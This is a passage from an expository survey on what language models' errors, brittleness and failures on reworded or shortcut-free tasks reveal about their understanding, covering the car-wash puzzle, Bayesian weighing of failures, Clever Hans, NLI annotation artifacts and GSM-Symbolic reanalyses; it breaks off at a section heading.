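# What Errors, Brittleness and Failures on Altered Tasks Show About Understanding in Language Models

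## What does it mean to infer a lack of understanding from mistakes?

The leading large language models match or beat people on tests of graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and programming. They also make mistakes that look absurd next to those results, often when someone changes one detail of a problem they can solve. Many researchers infer from such mistakes that the models do not understand what they write. Others answer that the mistakes have different causes, or that people make similar ones.

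An argument that a model lacks understanding can start from its mistake on a simple question, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash to have a car washed. The answer is "drive" at any distance, because the car has to be there. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, put questions of this form to seven models, varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and measured the probability each model gave to "walk" and to "drive" as its final answer. At two kilometres, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B favoured "drive", but at 100 metres it favoured "walk" by average odds of several hundred to one. A one-line version of the puzzle had spread on social media in February 2026. The company Opper AI then tried it on 53 models and found only five that answered correctly on repeated trials.

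People who see the two answers side by side tend to take "walk" as a sign that the model never understood why the car has to come along. They also tend to stop giving it credit for "drive".

### Language models and understanding

A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Its core is a neural network, a long calculation that depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes a sequence of tokens and gives a probability for every token that might come next. After "To be or not to", a good model gives "be" a high probability. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe two stages of training. In pretraining, an automatic procedure runs through text and code, often trillions of words, and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the token that comes next in the text gets a higher probability. The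 pretrained model continues text well but follows instructions badly. In posttraining, developers train it further on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked, which turns it into something like a chatbot. To write a reply, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

Developers train reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, further on worked solutions and then on problems whose answers a program can check, rewarding correct attempts. These models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) point out in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that the same model can fail a problem when it has room for only a few steps and solve it when it has room for more.

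Knowing that a language model predicts the next token doesn't settle whether it understands, because the goal a system was trained on doesn't fully describe what it became able to do. Predicting the next token after "2 + 2 =", for example, already requires some way of getting to 4. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for ruling out understanding on the grounds that a model only predicts the next token. Researchers therefore have to look at trained models, and mistakes are among the most visible things about them.

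Millière and Buckner warn that researchers who use "understanding" in different senses end up talking past one another. A modest sense is enough for an argument from mistakes. In this sense, understanding is a grasp of what words or a problem mean that lets one answer correctly across the cases it covers. Someone who understands what a car wash is for will say to drive there to get the car washed, whether it is 100 metres or two kilometres away, but will say to walk if the errand is to buy a gift card at the counter. Some philosophers require more, such as conscious experience or an intention to communicate. On those stricter senses, even a flawless record would not show understanding, so much less would depend on whether a model makes mistakes.

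### The inference in three steps

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, introduce the argument with the example of a student who does well on a tutor's arithmetic tests. The tutor concludes that the student has mastered the operations, but then learns that the student scores no better than chance on tests set by other instructors. Those scores are hard to reconcile with a real grasp of arithmetic, so the tutor looks for another explanation of the good marks. The student may be cheating, or may have memorised the answers to questions the tutor has been reusing.

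Applied to a language model, the reasoning has three steps:

1. If a model has a certain ability, it should do well on every type of task for which that ability is enough.
2. The model fails at some task of that type.
3. So one should become less confident that the model has the ability, because the ability no longer best explains the model's successes.

Grzankowski and colleagues call this the Robustness Strategy. It is an inference to the best explanation: one accepts the hypothesis that best explains the facts and gives it up when a better one is found. They accept that the strategy can reveal something about what models can do, but they object to how easily people apply it.

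The second step requires that the ability in dispute is enough for success at the task. Models often answer incorrectly when asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". The model receives that word as a few chunks, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", and has no direct access to the letters inside them. If counting is the ability in dispute, the failure doesn't satisfy the second step, because being able to count isn't enough when one can't see the things to be counted. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a limit of perception.

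The student's case is also stronger than the three steps require, since one failed task would satisfy them and the student fails everywhere outside one tutor's classroom. Much of the story's persuasiveness comes from that breadth, so a critic who has found a single odd answer from a model can't assume that answer is equally strong evidence of a lack of understanding.

### Two conclusions that a failure might support

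Someone can argue from a model's mistakes either that its earlier success no longer proves it has an ability, or that it doesn't have the ability at all. Writers conflate these conclusions, but evidence that supports the first can be far too weak to support the second.

One of the seven models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, favoured "drive" at 100 metres in all six phrasings of the car wash question that Li and colleagues tried. They compared its preferences with those for a trip to a coffee shop, where only distance matters. In both cases, its preference for walking faded with distance in nearly the same way, and it was weak even for coffee 10 metres away. This suggests that the model's correct answer owes a good deal to a general lean towards driving, so it is poor evidence that the model had worked out that the car must be there.

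A wrong answer doesn't show that the errand made no difference to the model. In all seven models, replacing the coffee shop with the car wash moved the preference towards driving by a roughly constant amount. For Qwen3-32B, the change multiplied the odds of "drive" by about 18 on average, which was far too little to change the answer at short distances. The word "car" alone might pull a model towards "drive" by association, with no grasp of the errand, and this comparison can't rule that out. But the claim that the model ignores the purpose of the trip is much stronger than the claim that its right answer proves little, and Qwen3-32B's wrong answer at 100 metres does not establish the stronger claim.

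Cognitive scientists' standard terms for this gap are competence and performance, which the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in 1965. Competence is a system's capacity to meet a task's standard under suitable conditions, and performance is how well its actual behaviour meets that standard on a given occasion. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or know the material and still perform badly by freezing in the exam. Millière and Rathkopf word the definitions in terms of capacity to avoid assuming in advance that a language model knows anything. They also complain that people who study language models use the distinction almost only to discount successes, although psychologists who study humans use it to discount failures as well. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that passing one test does not establish a capacity and that failing one does not prove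 it is absent.

Critics do have a reason to be harder on models' successes, because models can get answers right in ways that people rarely do. The best known is data contamination, where a model's training data contains test items or close variants of them. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, gave nine models the first 40% of the words of some well-known riddles and asked for the rest, word for word. All nine almost exactly reproduced one riddle, whose answer is an echo, so a correct answer to it doesn't show whether a model solved the riddle or remembered it. Across the whole set, the better a model recalled a riddle, the more often it answered the original correctly and the less often it answered a slightly altered version correctly.

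Contamination is usually harder to prove than this, because companies rarely disclose their training data. It is also unclear how similar a training example must be to a test item to count as contamination. If a test asks where Sally will look for her marble and the training data contain the same story about Anna and a coin, Grzankowski and colleagues would say it is reasonable to call the test contaminated. The item becomes a fair test at some point between changing the names and writing a wholly new story, but nobody has said exactly where that point is.

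A model is brittle when it succeeds at a task but fails after a change that should not make the task harder, as when it answers a question about a trip to the car wash correctly but gets it wrong when the trip is shorter. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) treats inconsistent results across minor variations as a separate type of failure from those that stem from the design of the models. The three-step inference uses brittleness as evidence. One possible explanation for brittleness is contamination, meaning that the original item was in the training data and the altered one wasn't.

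### How much should one failure count?

A failure is evidence against an ability to the extent that it was more likely without the ability than with it. People often see that a model that can't do arithmetic would probably fail a test, but forget to ask how often a model that can do arithmetic would also fail it.

Suppose an observer is 80% confident that a model can do arithmetic. The model then fails a test that it would have a 30% chance of failing if it had the ability and a 90% chance of failing if it lacked it. Out of 100 such models before the test, 80 would have the ability and 24 of those would fail, while 20 would lack it and 18 of those would fail. Since 24 of the 42 failures would come from models with the ability, the observer's confidence should drop from 80% to 57%. The observer should still think it slightly more likely than not that the model can do arithmetic.

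Now suppose the observer knows that a cause unrelated to the ability, such as an answer format the models handle badly, makes most of them fail. A model fails with probability 0.8 if it has the ability and 0.9 if it doesn't. Then 64 of the 80 models with the ability fail, as do 18 of the 20 without it. Of the 82 models that fail, 64 have the ability, or 78%, so seeing a model fail barely changes the observer's estimate that it has the ability, which was 80% before the test.

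The general rule is Bayes' theorem. If $A$ stands for having the ability and $F$ for the failure, then

$$P(A \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(F \mid A)\,P(A) + P(F \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)}.$$

How strongly a failure counts as evidence depends on the ratio between its probability if the model understands and its probability if it doesn't. A ratio of 0.3 to 0.9 is stronger evidence than 0.8 to 0.9 because it is further from one. The same applies to successes. If a riddle appears widely online, a model might answer it correctly with probability 0.95 if it can reason through riddles and 0.9 if it can't. A correct answer would then raise confidence that it can reason through them only from 80% to 81%.

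On a strict reading, the first step of the three-step inference means that a model with the ability has zero probability of failing, so a single failure would prove that the model lacks it. We don't hold people to that standard, since an accountant who miscopies a digit can still add. Grzankowski and colleagues avoid the strict reading by concluding only that a failure should lower our confidence that the model has the ability.

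The starting probability matters too. An observer who began at 20% and accepts the same likelihoods (0.3 and 0.9) ends up at about 8%. The two observers agree on how strong the evidence from the failure is but still disagree about the model, which may be part of why the public argument remains unresolved.

Additional failures add much evidence only if they are independent. If the chance of failing each test is 0.3 with understanding and 0.9 without it, three independent failures lower the first observer's confidence in understanding from 80% to 13%. Ten failures on reworded questions count for little more than one if the same answer format caused them all. The student's failures are strong evidence against understanding because different instructors wrote the tests, and it is hard to think of a single outside cause that would explain them all.

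Figures such as 0.3 or 0.8 have to come from judgement, or better, from further experiments that show how often a model fails when it plainly has the knowledge. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran one such experiment in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* They wrote 1,145 requests that contain an impossible premise buried among numbers, such as a plan to carry water in a slotted spoon, and gave them to 12 models. The best model spotted the problem and declined to go along in 54.8% of cases, and eight of the 12 did so in fewer than 30%. One model, GLM-5.1, pointed out the problem and then carried on with the impossible task anyway in 44% of all cases. When the researchers returned to failures of this kind and asked about the premise without the surrounding task, models often gave the relevant fact correctly. Failure on these items is therefore common even in a model that has the fact, so it is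 weak evidence that the fact is missing. The researchers also made the set harder by keeping the items on which a strong model had failed.

In the opening example, Li and colleagues measured the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" without letting the models write out any steps, which may well make failure more likely in a model that could have reached the right answer. In a later experiment, they let ten models respond normally to 100 everyday dilemmas. The models chose correctly 73% of the time when the catch was that some object had to be present, as at the car wash, and at least 92% of the time for every other kind of catch. Being unable to write out steps therefore doesn't fully explain the failures, and this second result deserves more weight than the first.

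### Which ability is in question?

All of this assumes that everyone agrees on which ability is being judged. Suppose a model adds any two small numbers correctly but makes a mistake when it multiplies two twenty-digit numbers. The mistake counts against its ability to do arithmetic, but hardly counts against its ability to add small numbers, because a model that can add small numbers is about as likely to get the long multiplication wrong as one that can't.

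Grzankowski and colleagues call this the specificity problem and illustrate it with belief. People usually feel some discomfort when evidence contradicts what they believe. On a narrow account of belief, that discomfort is part of believing, so a system without it has no beliefs. On a loose account, anything that makes simple assertions or adapts its choices to the situation has beliefs, including a chess computer. Testing can't settle which account is right, since designing a test requires assuming one of them.

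What a mistake shows about a model's understanding depends heavily on which ability it is taken to test. Li and colleagues also gave 14 models a broader set of questions in which some unstated requirement rules out the tempting answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 99.4% of the time when the chosen means could not do the job, as with carrying a sofa home on foot, but 60.6% of the time when an object had to be at the destination. So GPT-5.4 mostly notices unstated requirements, but it does not reliably notice that a thing has to be present before anyone can work on it. A critic who posts the car wash answer as proof that models lack common sense is judging the broadest ability available by the kind of question on which the models do worst.

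Wu and colleagues conclude from the slotted spoon example that their models have the necessary common sense but fail to use it. That is right if the ability in question is knowing that a slotted spoon won't hold water. But the working sense of understanding requires correct answers across the cases it covers, and one could fairly say that someone who states the fact and then plans to use the spoon anyway hasn't fully understood the situation. The experiment makes it unlikely that the models lack the fact, but whether the ability includes applying it is a question of definition that has to be settled by argument.

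Anyone who redefines an ability after seeing the results can reach whatever verdict they like. A defender can narrow it to the questions the model got right, or a critic can demand so much that no human has it either. Defining the ability before the test avoids this. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes doing so with families of problems that can be made larger without changing the skill they require. Its test case is putting things in order from comparisons, such as working out who is tallest if Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl. A program can generate such problems with three people or three hundred, in many different wordings. A model that handles a longer list than its predecessor gets a better score, but it may only have widened the range of problems it can solve without mastering ordering in general.

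This is a clear improvement on arguing over single items, but the specificity problem remains. Someone still has to decide whether ordering three hundred people takes the same skill as ordering three, and a person doing it without paper would run out of memory well before the reasoning became too hard. Grzankowski and colleagues think the extreme cases are easy enough, since hardly anyone would deny a model an ability merely because its pattern of right and wrong answers differs in some way from the human one, or excuse a catastrophic run of errors. The disputes are about models that make unhuman mistakes on some tasks but match or beat people on others. Whether such a model has the ability depends on what one takes the ability to be.

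## Do right answers reached through irrelevant cues count against understanding?

Right answers can also raise doubts about understanding, if a system turns out to have reached them by following a cue that has nothing to do with the task. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut when it is correlated with the right answer in a dataset but isn't what makes the answer right. They call apparent ability that is really a response to unnoticed cues the Clever Hans effect, after a horse.

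### The horse that seemed to do arithmetic

In 1904 a horse called Hans drew crowds to a Berlin courtyard by tapping out the answers to sums with his hoof. His owner, the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, had spent four years teaching him and never charged admission. A commission looked for tricks that September and found none. Oskar Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (German 1907, English 1911) reports the experiments that explained the performance.

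Pfungst, a psychologist, first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. When someone showed Hans a number on a card that nobody else could see, Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials. When the questioner knew the number, he was right in 98% of 42 trials. In the addition test, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could have known the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. The men then repeated each sum after telling each other their numbers, and Hans got 29 of 31 right. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial, so the difference can't be explained by Hans being tired or uncooperative.

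He then put large blinders on Hans. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could still see the questioner, and in 6% of the 35 in which he certainly couldn't. Hans wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort doesn't explain the difference.

Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten closely. Questioners leaned forward very slightly after asking, to watch the hoof, and jerked their heads up a little when the taps reached the right number. Hans started tapping at the first movement and stopped at the second. Von Osten and the other questioners did not know they were doing this. Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. When he asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent over until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14, and 26 tests like this came out much the same way.

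Pfungst concluded that Hans could "neither read, count nor make calculations". This is a much stronger claim than saying that his successes were poor evidence of those abilities, and the blinder trials are the best support for it. A horse that could add, but had learned to get carrots by following people's posture, would also have tapped 14. It might also have gone wrong when a questioner who didn't know the answer moved their head at the wrong moment. With blinders on, Hans had no posture to follow and still failed. He strained to see the questioner, which may have made him miss some answers, but a horse that could count would probably have got more than two out of 35 right.

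Pfungst was more cautious about animals in general. He thought Hans had not provided the proof of animal thought that many people expected, but he did not rule out traces of conceptual thought in the species closest to humans.

### How a language model learns a shortcut

Tests of natural language inference give language models similar cues. Each item is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The model has to assume the premise is true and label the hypothesis "entailment" if it must then be true, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if it could be either.

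Training a model on this task takes hundreds of thousands of pairs, so two widely used datasets, SNLI and MNLI, used paid crowd workers to write them. Each worker received a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Workers in a hurry fell back on habits. To write something false, they often added "no" or "nobody", or wrote about cats, since many of the photo captions used as premises in SNLI described dogs. To write something true, they replaced "dog" with "animal". The SNLI instructions may have encouraged this, because they gave "There are animals outdoors" as a sentence that follows from "Two dogs are running through a field".

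Training on these pairs rewards a model for treating "nobody" in the hypothesis as a sign of contradiction, whatever the premise means, because doing so lowers its error rate. The same pool of workers wrote the test items, so the cue also works on the test, and the problem can't be detected from the score.

To measure how much these habits reveal about the labels, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67% of SNLI's test items and about 53% of MNLI's correctly. Always giving the most common label would have scored about 35%. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), Poliak and colleagues found that hypothesis-only models did better than always giving the most common label on six of ten datasets.

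A high hypothesis-only score makes right answers on that dataset weak evidence of understanding, but it doesn't show that a model given both sentences ignores one of them. A student who has noticed that the longest option in a multiple-choice exam is usually right may still know the subject.

Gururangan and colleagues therefore split the test items into easy ones, which their classifier had got right, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three stronger models scored 87.6% on MNLI's easy items and 64.1% on the hard ones. The researchers took the gap to mean that the models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis, which seems right. But those cues had led the classifier to the wrong label on every hard item, so a model that used nothing else would have scored far below 64%. The models must have used something more, though it could have been another shortcut.

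### Tests in which the cue misleads

A model might rely on an irrelevant cue such as word overlap, answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to check whether models do this.

The premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", and a model that relies on word overlap gets this right. Swapping the two nouns in the premise gives "The actor was paid by the judge", which doesn't entail the hypothesis because the judge is now the one paying. The premise still contains the same words, so a model that relies on overlap again answers "entailment". To get both items right, a model has to take account of who paid whom.

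McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 pairs from templates. Overlap gives the right answer in half of them and the wrong answer in the other half. They tested four models they had trained on MNLI. The strongest was BERT, which Google had pretrained partly on filling in missing words and which they then trained further, or fine-tuned, on MNLI. All four models were nearly always right when overlap gave the right answer, but when it gave the wrong one, they were right less than 10% of the time in most cases, far below the 50% expected from guessing. BERT scored 0% on passives like the one about the judge.

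A score that far below chance is more informative than a merely poor one, because a model that guessed would get about half the items right, while being wrong almost every time takes a rule that consistently gives the wrong answer on these items. The difficulty of the items doesn't explain the result. Crowd workers averaged 76% on a sample and linguists 97%, and the crowd workers did about equally well whether or not the hypothesis followed. So there is good evidence that BERT, as trained on MNLI, couldn't reliably judge whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, even though it scored 84% on MNLI.

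*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) tested BERT on a task in which a model reads a claim and a reason and picks the assumption that connects them. For example, the claim is "Google is not a harmful monopoly", and the reason is "People can choose not to use Google". The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT's best run reached 77%, three points below the average for untrained people, but it did no better than chance when the test was changed so that cue words such as "not" no longer helped predict the right answer.

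The word "not" appeared in only one of the two options in 64% of the items, and choosing the option with "not" was right in 61% of those. Other common words were weaker cues. When Niven and Kao trained BERT on the options alone, without the claim and reason they were meant to connect, it still reached 71% accuracy.

They then made these cues useless by adding a copy of each test item with the same options but the claim reversed, so that Google *is* a harmful monopoly and the other option becomes the right one. A model that goes by the wording of the options picks the same one both times and gets exactly one item of each pair right. BERT's best score dropped to 53% and its average to 50%. Niven and Kao concluded that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". That seems right about what it had learned from this dataset, which had 1,210 training examples and plenty of cues, but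 the result doesn't show whether BERT could have learned the task from better examples.

Shortcuts don't always account for so much of a score. In *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, the journalist Ananya describes an experiment with a test in which models work out what a pronoun refers to. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, had scored above 80% on the test in some cases. Elazar and colleagues gave it nonsensical versions that people shouldn't be able to answer, and it still got at least 60% right, where guessing gives 50%. The model had clearly used cues to get some answers right, but on these figures they might explain only a third of its lead over guessing.

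### Did the training data reward the cue?

A defender of these models can reply that they learned a rule that worked on their training data. In MNLI's training set, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 examples in which word overlap gives the right answer and only 261 in which it gives the wrong one. In 133 of those 261, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these with a second shortcut about negation. Very little in the data would have pushed a model towards the right rule.

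McCoy and colleagues largely accept this reply. Earlier work had found BERT good at matching verbs to their subjects, which takes some ability to tell subjects from objects. So BERT probably had the grammatical information needed for HANS, but training on MNLI rarely required it to use that information to judge entailment. On this account, the failure is evidence against BERT's ability to judge entailment, but not much evidence about its grasp of grammar.

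If the data are to blame, better data should help. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples in the style of HANS to MNLI, about 8% of its original size, and retrained the models. Most of them now did very well on HANS. They could have memorised the templates, so the researchers repeated the training with some templates left out and tested the models on those. BERT's accuracy on one kind of sentence that it had not trained on rose from 1% to 93%. (An example is "The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor", from which it doesn't follow that the senator saw the actor.)

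The same experiment made BERT worse on some passives. BERT had been right on every passive that implies its hypothesis, such as "The judge was paid by the actor". When the researchers left that kind out of the added examples, BERT's accuracy on it fell to 0%. The added examples still contained many passives for which the answer was "no", so BERT had probably replaced one shortcut with another by learning to answer "no" to passives in general.

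Deleting the easy items has a similar drawback. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word mostly in the other two classes and makes it a cue for those. They suggest balancing cues across the labels, which is roughly what Niven and Kao later did with their reversed claims.

Another remedy is to have people write items that fool a strong model. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) used this method over three rounds to build a dataset, ANLI. Its cues are much weaker, and hypothesis-only models do poorly on it. But on the last two rounds, a RoBERTa model trained on ANLI gained almost nothing from the premise, scoring about 43% with both sentences and about 42% with the hypothesis alone.

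Training on the older data still has the same effect. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that its fine-tuned baseline models answered "entailment" on 94.7% of HANS items, although that is the right answer for only half of them.

Large language models can take these tests without being fine-tuned on the datasets. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) gave six models from Meta and Mistral a few solved examples in the prompt. The larger models far outperformed a fine-tuned BERT on ANLI, though none got above 70%. On MNLI, the researchers checked 40 answers from the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, that didn't match the dataset's labels, and found some ambiguity in every one. For one item, 31 out of 100 people chose the same "wrong" label as the model. Many of the remaining failures on MNLI are therefore poor evidence that the model lacks anything.

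### Do newer models still use the cues?

One way to find out is to delete words that a reader would need. If the nouns go from "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks", a contradiction from SNLI, what remains is "A is not taking for any of her". Nobody could say what that contradicts, but the "not" is still there. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, did this to MNLI and ANLI in November 2026 with eight large language models, and compared them with older fine-tuned ones. They measured how much of its lead over guessing a model keeps:

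$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{altered}} - c}{s_{\text{intact}} - c}$$

Here $s$ is accuracy and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing, which is one third for three labels. RoBERTa scored 87.8% on intact MNLI items and 72.8% on items without nouns, so it kept 72% of its lead over guessing.

Every model that answered directly kept 36% to 72% on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Size made little difference. The open models OLMo 3 7B and 32B kept 68% and 70% on MNLI. The reasoning model Grok 4.7 kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, a smaller gap than any of the other models had. This is one model tested on 400 items per dataset, so the result may not hold for reasoning models in general.

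Deleting words also pushed many models towards giving the same answer to everything. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave one label to 87% of the MNLI items without nouns. By raw accuracy, it kept only 22% of its lead, but correcting for its preference for that label raised the figure to 49%. About a third of the apparent loss therefore came from the skewed choice of label, and the rest was real.

Models may do so well on MNLI with the nouns removed because they remember the items from pretraining, since MNLI is old and widely copied, or because they use the cues that survive the deletion. If memory were the reason, accuracy should fall less on items whose text appears in the training data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis checked this against the public training text of an earlier OLMo version. Of 80 comparisons between items with and without a match, only seven showed a clear difference, and those went in both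 directions. Premises from ANLI's first round also appeared in the text far more often than premises from MNLI (72% against 21%), although the models' accuracy holds up better on MNLI.

For a more direct test, the researchers collected 368 new items that none of the models could have seen. The premises came from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote hypotheses for most of the items, 168 in the style of MNLI and 148 under instructions to avoid the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. The other 52 items paired sentences from earlier and later versions of the same article. Fourteen volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers dropped any item on which a label disagreed. The table gives the range across models for the two written sets. The last column leaves out Grok 4.7, which was not tested on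 that part.

| Style of item | Accuracy on intact items | Lead kept without nouns | Lead kept with only nouns and verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI style | 98–100% | 50–75% | 42–59% |
| Without the known cues | 93–98% | 37–57% | 62–74% |

With the nouns removed, every model kept more of its lead on the MNLI-style items. That advantage reversed in every model tested when only nouns and verbs were kept, which removes the words that carry the cues, such as "not" and "some". The items were new to the models, so memory can't explain either result, and the study attributes the robustness to shortcuts.

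Most items had only one annotator, none of the annotators was a native English speaker, and the cue-free hypotheses were also longer, although length alone wouldn't easily explain the reversal. On MNLI itself, the link between cues in the hypothesis and robustness was clear in only three of the eight models, so memory may still play a part in the other five.

Models can also answer without using either shortcuts or the evidence. On yes/no questions from biomedicine, which have no comparable cues in their wording, models kept 64% to 89% of their lead when the supporting passage was removed, most likely because they already knew the answers.

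Talman and Chatzikyriakidis argue that a benchmark score "neither confirms nor refutes understanding". That is fair for a score on MNLI alone, but their other results make it unlikely that the newer models have only the shortcut. All eight of these models scored at least 93% on intact items without the known cues. OLMo 3 32B was right on 87.4% of the MNLI items where a hypothesis-only classifier picks the wrong label, and on 93.6% of the rest. The best model that Gururangan and colleagues tested in 2018 scored 64.1% and 87.6% on a similar split. Hans had only the cue, so he followed it to 14. The cue helps OLMo 3 32B when the nouns are missing, but the model seldom follows it to a wrong answer when it has the whole sentence.

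## What does it show when rewording a problem lowers a model's score?

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted words that a reader would need. Other researchers change only the parts of a problem that a reader could ignore, such as the names in a story or the layout of the text, and check whether the model still answers correctly. They call such a controlled change a perturbation.

Suppose Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday. Anyone who understands the problem works out 44 + 58 + 2 × 44 = 190. If he picks $x$ kiwis on Friday and $y$ on Saturday, the total is always $3x + y$. This formula stays the same if someone changes the name or the fruit, rewrites the sentences, or adds a remark about the weather, so a solver who has found it should do just as well after those changes. New numbers affect only the final arithmetic. A model that follows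 the wording of similar problems from its training data might do well on the original and worse on the new version, so a drop in score looks like a way to detect such a model.

### School problems with new names and numbers

The best-known test of this kind is Apple's *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025). It turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, into templates with blanks for names and numbers. Each template was filled in 50 times, and 25 models were tested on the resulting 5,000 variants. The models range from open models with two billion weights to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. They are now old, as the preprint dates from October 2024.

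The reported drops range from 0.3 points for GPT-4o to 9.2 points for an early version of Mistral 7B. Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 87% on the original problems and 79.1% on the variants. Changing only the names did not lower its score (88.6%), but changing only the numbers lowered it to 83.1%.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also split the variants into 50 sets of 100 and found that Gemma's best set was more than 12 points above its worst. They write that nobody would expect such variation from a pupil with real mathematical understanding. But they don't report testing any pupils, and people also make mistakes when a problem changes slightly. Some variation is also due to chance. If a solver has a 79% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, luck alone will give its scores a standard deviation of about 4 points, and Gemma's was 3. The variation does show that Gemma gets some versions of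 a question right and others wrong, but ordinary slips would have the same effect.

Another experiment added conditions to the problems. For example, a problem about a phone call whose price drops after 10 minutes gained a second price drop after 25 minutes, and then a discount on large bills. Gemma's score fell to 41.8% and GPT-4o's to 88%. Each added condition requires more work, so these drops are evidence of greater difficulty rather than brittleness.

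Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesise that "current LLMs are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead try to reproduce steps from their training data.

### Which of the drops are real?

The 5,000 answers aren't independent, since a model that misreads how the phone call is priced will probably get most of the 50 versions of that problem wrong. The comparison also relies on only 100 answers to the original problems, so three lucky answers among those are enough to create a three-point drop.

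Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models with an analysis that allows for this. For each model they estimated

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 V_{ij} + u_i .$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability of a right answer to version $j$ of question $i$, and $V_{ij}$ is 1 for a variant and 0 for the original. The term $u_i$ represents how easy question $i$ is for the model overall, so $\beta_1$ measures the effect of being a variant. To estimate how much $\beta_1$ could vary by chance, they resampled the questions 2,000 times, keeping each question together with all its versions.

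Only eight of the 20 models had a statistically significant drop at the usual 5% level. Twenty tests at that level should produce about one false alarm even if no model is affected. After a correction for this, only Microsoft's phi-2 still had a significant drop, from 60% to 39.7%.

Llama 3 8B Instruct lost 7.1 points but still missed the threshold, and 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the variants than on the originals. Luck alone is an unlikely explanation for such a lopsided result, although the 20 results aren't independent because all the models answered the same 100 questions. There is probably a general drop, but the data are too limited to estimate its size for most models.

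The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said the range did not grow significantly. Their example template shows how this can happen. In the original problem, a boy has 31 blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 rings, and a tube of balls brings the total to 62, so the tube holds 14. In the template, the total is at least 100 and the answer at least 85. Długosz and colleagues measured a question's load by adding the base-10 logarithms of its numbers. The original toy problem comes to 5.1, and a variant with 60, 45, 70 and 300 comes to 7.8. When they added this measure to the equation, the drop stopped being significant in four of the eight models. A model that has trouble with large numbers has a real weakness, but it can still choose correctly which numbers to add and which to subtract.

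The eight models also failed in different ways when the researchers reworded the worked examples in the prompt:

- phi-2 went on losing points on the variants as long as it did the sums itself. When it wrote a short program and left the sums to the computer, it scored 63% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants, which points to arithmetic.
- Gemma 2B stopped dropping once the examples listed the known quantities first. It may have had trouble keeping track of which number belonged to what.
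- Llama 3 8B often returned nothing at all in a new format, and its score on the original problems fell from 55% to as low as 16%.
- For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, the researchers found no better explanation than patterns learnt from the training data.

These diagnoses are guesses from the models' behaviour, and the models are all small and old. Even so, Mirzadeh and colleagues' general explanation seems to fit only two of the eight.

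A more recent model's score hardly drops. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, Kutakh (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 pairs of original and altered problems. It scored 97.9% on the originals and 96.6% on the altered problems. In 18 pairs it solved only the original, and in five only the altered problem. If the pairs were independent, a split this uneven would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, but they aren't, because they come from the same 100 templates. The altered problems were also public before the model's training data ended, so it may have seen them.

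Some of the remaining errors may not be the model's. In one problem, Pat has a flower bed 111 feet long. Her flowers grow 12 inches wide, and she leaves 1.5 feet between plants. She already owns 17 flowers and must buy the rest at 6 dollars each. Haiku kept answering about 162 dollars, while the answer key gives 342. Kutakh suspects a failure of understanding, though he allows that the problem may be ambiguous. The key's figure comes from dividing 111 by 1.5, which leaves no room for the flowers. If each flower takes up a foot, exactly 45 fit and Pat pays 168 dollars, so Haiku's answer was one flower short.

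### Is the extra sentence really irrelevant?

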